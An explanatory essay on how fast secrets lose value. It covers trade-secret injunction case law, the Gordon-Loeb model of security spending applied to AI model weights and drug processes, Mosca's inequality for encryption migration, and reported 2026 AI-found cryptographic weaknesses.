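The owner of a stolen trade secret can ask a US court for an injunction forbidding the thief to use it. Lawyers call an injunction permanent if it comes with the final judgment, even if it lasts only a year. According to the official commentary on the model law that most states have adopted, an injunction should last just long enough to remove the thief's lead over honest competitors.

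A 1965 appeal shows how a court can decide how long to protect a secret. Mincom, a division of 3M, spent four years developing a tape recorder that kept its tape moving at an unusually steady speed. The head of the programme left in 1962 to co-found Winston Research, which hired many of Mincom's technicians and built an equally accurate machine in about 14 months. The trial judge banned Winston from using Mincom's specifications for two years. On appeal, 3M sought a permanent ban, while Winston wanted the ban removed.

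In *Winston Research Corporation v. Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company*, Judge Browning (1965) upheld the two-year ban on Winston. 3M was about to sell its machine, so competitors would soon be able to examine it lawfully. Browning reasoned that Winston should therefore have to wait about as long as those competitors would need to build their own machines. He took the 14 months Winston had spent building its machine as a fair measure of that time, but accepted a longer ban, partly because outsiders would first have to find out how 3M's machine worked.

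Winston had saved up to 34 months compared with Mincom's four years, so the ban was ten months shorter than the apparent head start. That gap is reasonable because a competitor who could take apart a finished machine would also need less than four years. Browning also struck out a ban on using what the engineers had learned about "what not to do", because it would have stopped them from using their ordinary skill and experience. It is therefore hard for a court to stop people from using what they know about failed attempts, which James Lewis thought so useful to Chinese weapons makers.

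Few judges reason this carefully about how long an injunction should last. *An Empirical Analysis of Permanent Injunction Life in Trade Secret Misappropriation Cases* (Oswald, 2024) examined 53 federal cases from 2009 to 2022 and found that 42 ended in an injunction with no stated length. In most of these, the parties had hardly argued about the length. The other 11 injunctions had fixed lengths, with a median of two years and a mean of two years and four months.

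The reasons for those lengths differ. In Strikepoint Trading's case, the judge chose one year because the information would by then have "grown stale". Another judge gave Epic Systems four years because its information would have limited value after that. Brocade, a maker of network equipment, won four bans lasting from two years eight months to five years one month. Each matched the time an expert said it had taken to develop the secrets. But some of the shortest periods apparently came from employment contracts, so the two-year median doesn't measure how long secrets stay valuable.

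A secret can last longer than the advantage it gives. One judge in Oswald's sample permanently banned a company and two of its founders from using a stolen formula for cattle shampoo, because the formula would otherwise have stayed secret indefinitely. The same judge barred the two founders from the livestock haircare business for only three years, the time they would reasonably have needed to develop a similar formula.

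A secret can also lose its legal protection before anyone uncovers it. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that a secret in a product made by the American company TAOS became accessible once a competitor could have reverse-engineered the product, according to Osha Attorneys. WilmerHale quotes the court's finding that this would have taken roughly a week. The product went on sale by January 2005, so the court treated the secret as accessible from the end of February, although the competitor did not examine the product until 2006. Drug processes and model weights are less exposed to this risk, because customers cannot recover them exactly from a medicine or a model's answers.

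Courts are too slow to protect secrets that go out of date quickly. Oswald drew her sample from a group of 161 cases, and the median case in that group took 791 days. An open-weight model would probably have overtaken stolen weights long before then. Judges can issue a preliminary injunction much sooner, but that doesn't help against a thief the owner hasn't identified or one outside the court's reach.

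### How much protection is worth buying

The standard model of security spending comes from Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two professors at the University of Maryland. *Investing in Cybersecurity* sets out its terms:

- *v* is the vulnerability, meaning the probability of a breach under current conditions.
- *L* is the loss in dollars if the breach happens, so *vL* is the expected loss.
- *z* is the additional spending on security.
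- *S*(*z*, *v*) is the probability of a breach that remains after that spending.

The owner should choose the *z* that gives the largest net benefit:

[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*.

Gordon and Loeb showed that, for two broad classes of breach function, the best amount to spend on security (*z*) is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), where both men taught, describes it as generally only a small fraction of that loss.

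A simple case shows where the number comes from. If each extra dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, then *S* = *v* × *e*^(−*kz*), where *k* measures how effective the spending is, and the best amount to spend is ln(*kvL*)/*k*. As a share of the expected loss, that is ln(*x*)/*x*, where *x* = *kvL*, which peaks at 1/*e* when *x* = *e*. The share is smaller when security works very well, because a small sum removes most of the risk, and when it works badly, because little of it is worth buying. When *x* is below 1, even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss.

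The original model covers a single period with a fixed loss. To see what happens when the loss shrinks, suppose that the theft of a new model's weights would cost its developer $100 million on release day, and that the chance of theft is 2% a month. The expected loss is $2 million a month, and with the most favourable *k* the developer should spend about $736,000 a month. If the loss halves every *H* months while *k* and *v* stay the same, the best spending falls in a straight line:

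$736,000 × (1 − 0.69 × *t*/*H*).

Extra spending on protection falls to zero after 1.44 half-lives. With a half-life of four months, the developer should be spending an extra $226,000 a month at four months after release, and nothing extra from about the sixth month. For a drug process with the same starting loss and a half-life of ten years, extra spending would be worthwhile for more than 14 years.

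In practice a developer can hardly dismantle its security after six months, because by then it has a newer model to protect. A short shelf life is therefore more useful for deciding which files deserve the best protection than for setting the total budget. In *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021) added time to the original model of security spending by assuming that the defences wear out, rather than the secret. They found that using those defences cost less than the original model implied, which makes more spending worthwhile. In *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021), by contrast, a coming change in technology can make it sensible to spend less.

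The 37% ceiling depends on the model's assumptions, and researchers who let attackers respond to the defences generally find that the owner should spend more. *L* also counts only the owner's loss. If stolen weights could do $1 billion of damage to hospitals and other outsiders, counting that damage would raise the ceiling elevenfold, but the developer has no financial reason to count it unless it expects to pay for it.

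### When detection still helps

Genentech learned of JHL's thefts more than three years after they began. If the documents' value halved every ten years, about 80% of it would have remained, and Genentech still stopped all four copies before any reached the market. If the value of stolen AI model weights halved every four months, only about a thousandth would have remained after the same delay, so finding the thief would have protected almost none of it.

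Protecting weights therefore matters most from the end of training until a few months after release. An alarm that goes off while an intruder is still transferring the file out of the network is far more useful than a thorough investigation a year later. The investigation could still protect the next model, especially if the intruder still has access.

The owner of a long-lived secret has more time to respond but must keep thieves out for much longer. A 1% chance of theft each year adds up to 22% over 25 years. To keep the total below 5%, the owner would have to hold the yearly risk to about 0.2%, even as staff, suppliers and computer systems change. Encryption is particularly hard to rely on for that long, because an attacker can copy an encrypted file today and wait for someone to find a way to decrypt it.

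### Mosca's inequality

The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca devised a simple test for whether an organisation is changing its encryption soon enough. It is already too late to protect everything if

years of secrecy needed + years to change the encryption > years until the encryption breaks.

Suppose a company's files must stay secret for 10 years, new encryption will take 3 years to install, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption 8 years from now. A file the company encrypts just before the changeover must stay secret until year 13, but an attacker who copied it can read it from year 8.

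The inequality covers files that the organisation has yet to encrypt. The time needed to change the encryption is irrelevant to a copy that an attacker already holds, because the new encryption cannot protect it. That copy is useful only if the secret is still valuable when the old encryption breaks. The table applies the hypothetical half-lives from the earlier model to a copy taken on the day the secret is created.

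| Secret | Half-life | Value left if opened after 1 year | After 5 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological drug | 10 years | 93% | 71% | 35% |
| Fighter aircraft | 15 years | 95% | 79% | 50% |
| Trading signal | 3 months | 6% | 0.0001% | Practically none |
| Model weights | 4 months | 13% | 0.003% | Practically none |

Drug and defence files are therefore much more exposed to this kind of theft than trading signals or today's weights. They are also easier to store in bulk, which matters because an attacker who cannot read the files has to guess which are worth keeping. Thousands of documents take up less space than one large model. Drug companies also hold patients' medical details, which stay sensitive even longer than the companies' processes because they can embarrass patients for life.

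Some trading and AI secrets are exceptions. A trading firm's infrastructure code might be useful for years, and so might an algorithmic insight that nobody else has discovered.

### The December 2026 warnings

Until recently, the usual reason for changing encryption was that a large quantum computer could break some common methods. In June 2026 President Trump signed two orders intended partly to protect existing systems from such a computer (Kelley, 2026, *Trump signs 2 orders to prepare the US for a quantum future*). NIST, the US standards agency, had already published post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics.

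AI may have made the deadline much earlier. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a significant attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and a better attack on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are not an immediate threat to the public.

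Three days earlier, three US agencies had said in a joint notice that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, in its own notice, had called them "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both descriptions could be accurate if the danger is mainly to secrets that must stay protected for years. An attack that nobody can yet carry out widely does little harm now, but it could eventually open files that somebody copied years ago.

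The companies named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot work out which files are at risk. Breaking the method that two computers use to agree on a key can expose everything they sent, whereas breaking a signature scheme lets an attacker forge messages or software updates but not read recorded files. Outsiders also do not know how soon other attackers will find the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings, but they point out that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research too.

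Both companies had planned to finish changing their own encryption several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. This cuts the second number in Mosca's inequality, the migration time, to about seven months at most. A drug maker or defence contractor that needs five years, perhaps because its factories and suppliers use old equipment, would keep creating vulnerable files until the end of 2031. It could reduce the damage by starting with the files that have to stay secret longest.

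### What AI developers protect first

AI developers have mostly set their security priorities by what a model can do rather than how long it will stay ahead. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a stricter security standard because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. One measure limited how fast data could leave its systems, which makes model weights harder to steal because the files are so large. The standard was meant to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers, but not the most capable states. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended the strongest protection for models that could automate AI research.

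The commitments of December 2026 follow the same approach. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The companies gave no details of the tighter security, so outsiders cannot judge how well it would work.

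Giving priority to the most capable models also makes sense because models become outdated quickly, and the newest is usually both the most dangerous and the furthest ahead of free alternatives. However, a US official who classifies a document must set a date or event for declassifying it, while the companies set neither for relaxing their protection. An obvious event would be the release of an open-weight model that is equally capable in the area that caused concern.

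### Is strong protection for weights urgent?

People who want much stronger protection, such as the RAND researchers, stress that a thief can run stolen weights almost at once and that nobody can take them back. The leaks of smaller models support both points. Serious defences also take years to build, while a dangerous new ability can appear within months, so a developer that waits for proof of the danger will start too late.

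The argument against spending heavily to keep weights secret is that it gains a developer only a short delay, because open-weight models catch up within about half a year by most estimates. It also holds that strict controls slow down the developer's own researchers, and that the money might do more good helping software makers and hospitals prepare for abilities that everyone will soon have. Nathan Lambert's optimism about the rush of security fixes in October 2026 lends this argument some support.

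The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about how much a few months of secrecy matter. The sceptics have the better case on commercial value, but a few months can matter a great deal for misuse if defenders use them to fix flaws. Stronger security for weights and faster repairs elsewhere therefore depend on each other.

The discoveries in cryptography make it more urgent to change encryption. Someone who stole an unreleased model that can find cryptographic weaknesses might have only a few months before others caught up, but in that time could find a weakness and use it to open files copied over many years. The weights would soon be out of date, but the drug processes and aircraft designs in those files would still be useful. If open-weight models catch up in cryptography as quickly as they recently have in cybersecurity, Anthropic and OpenAI may finish changing their own encryption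 just in time, but organisations that need several years will not.
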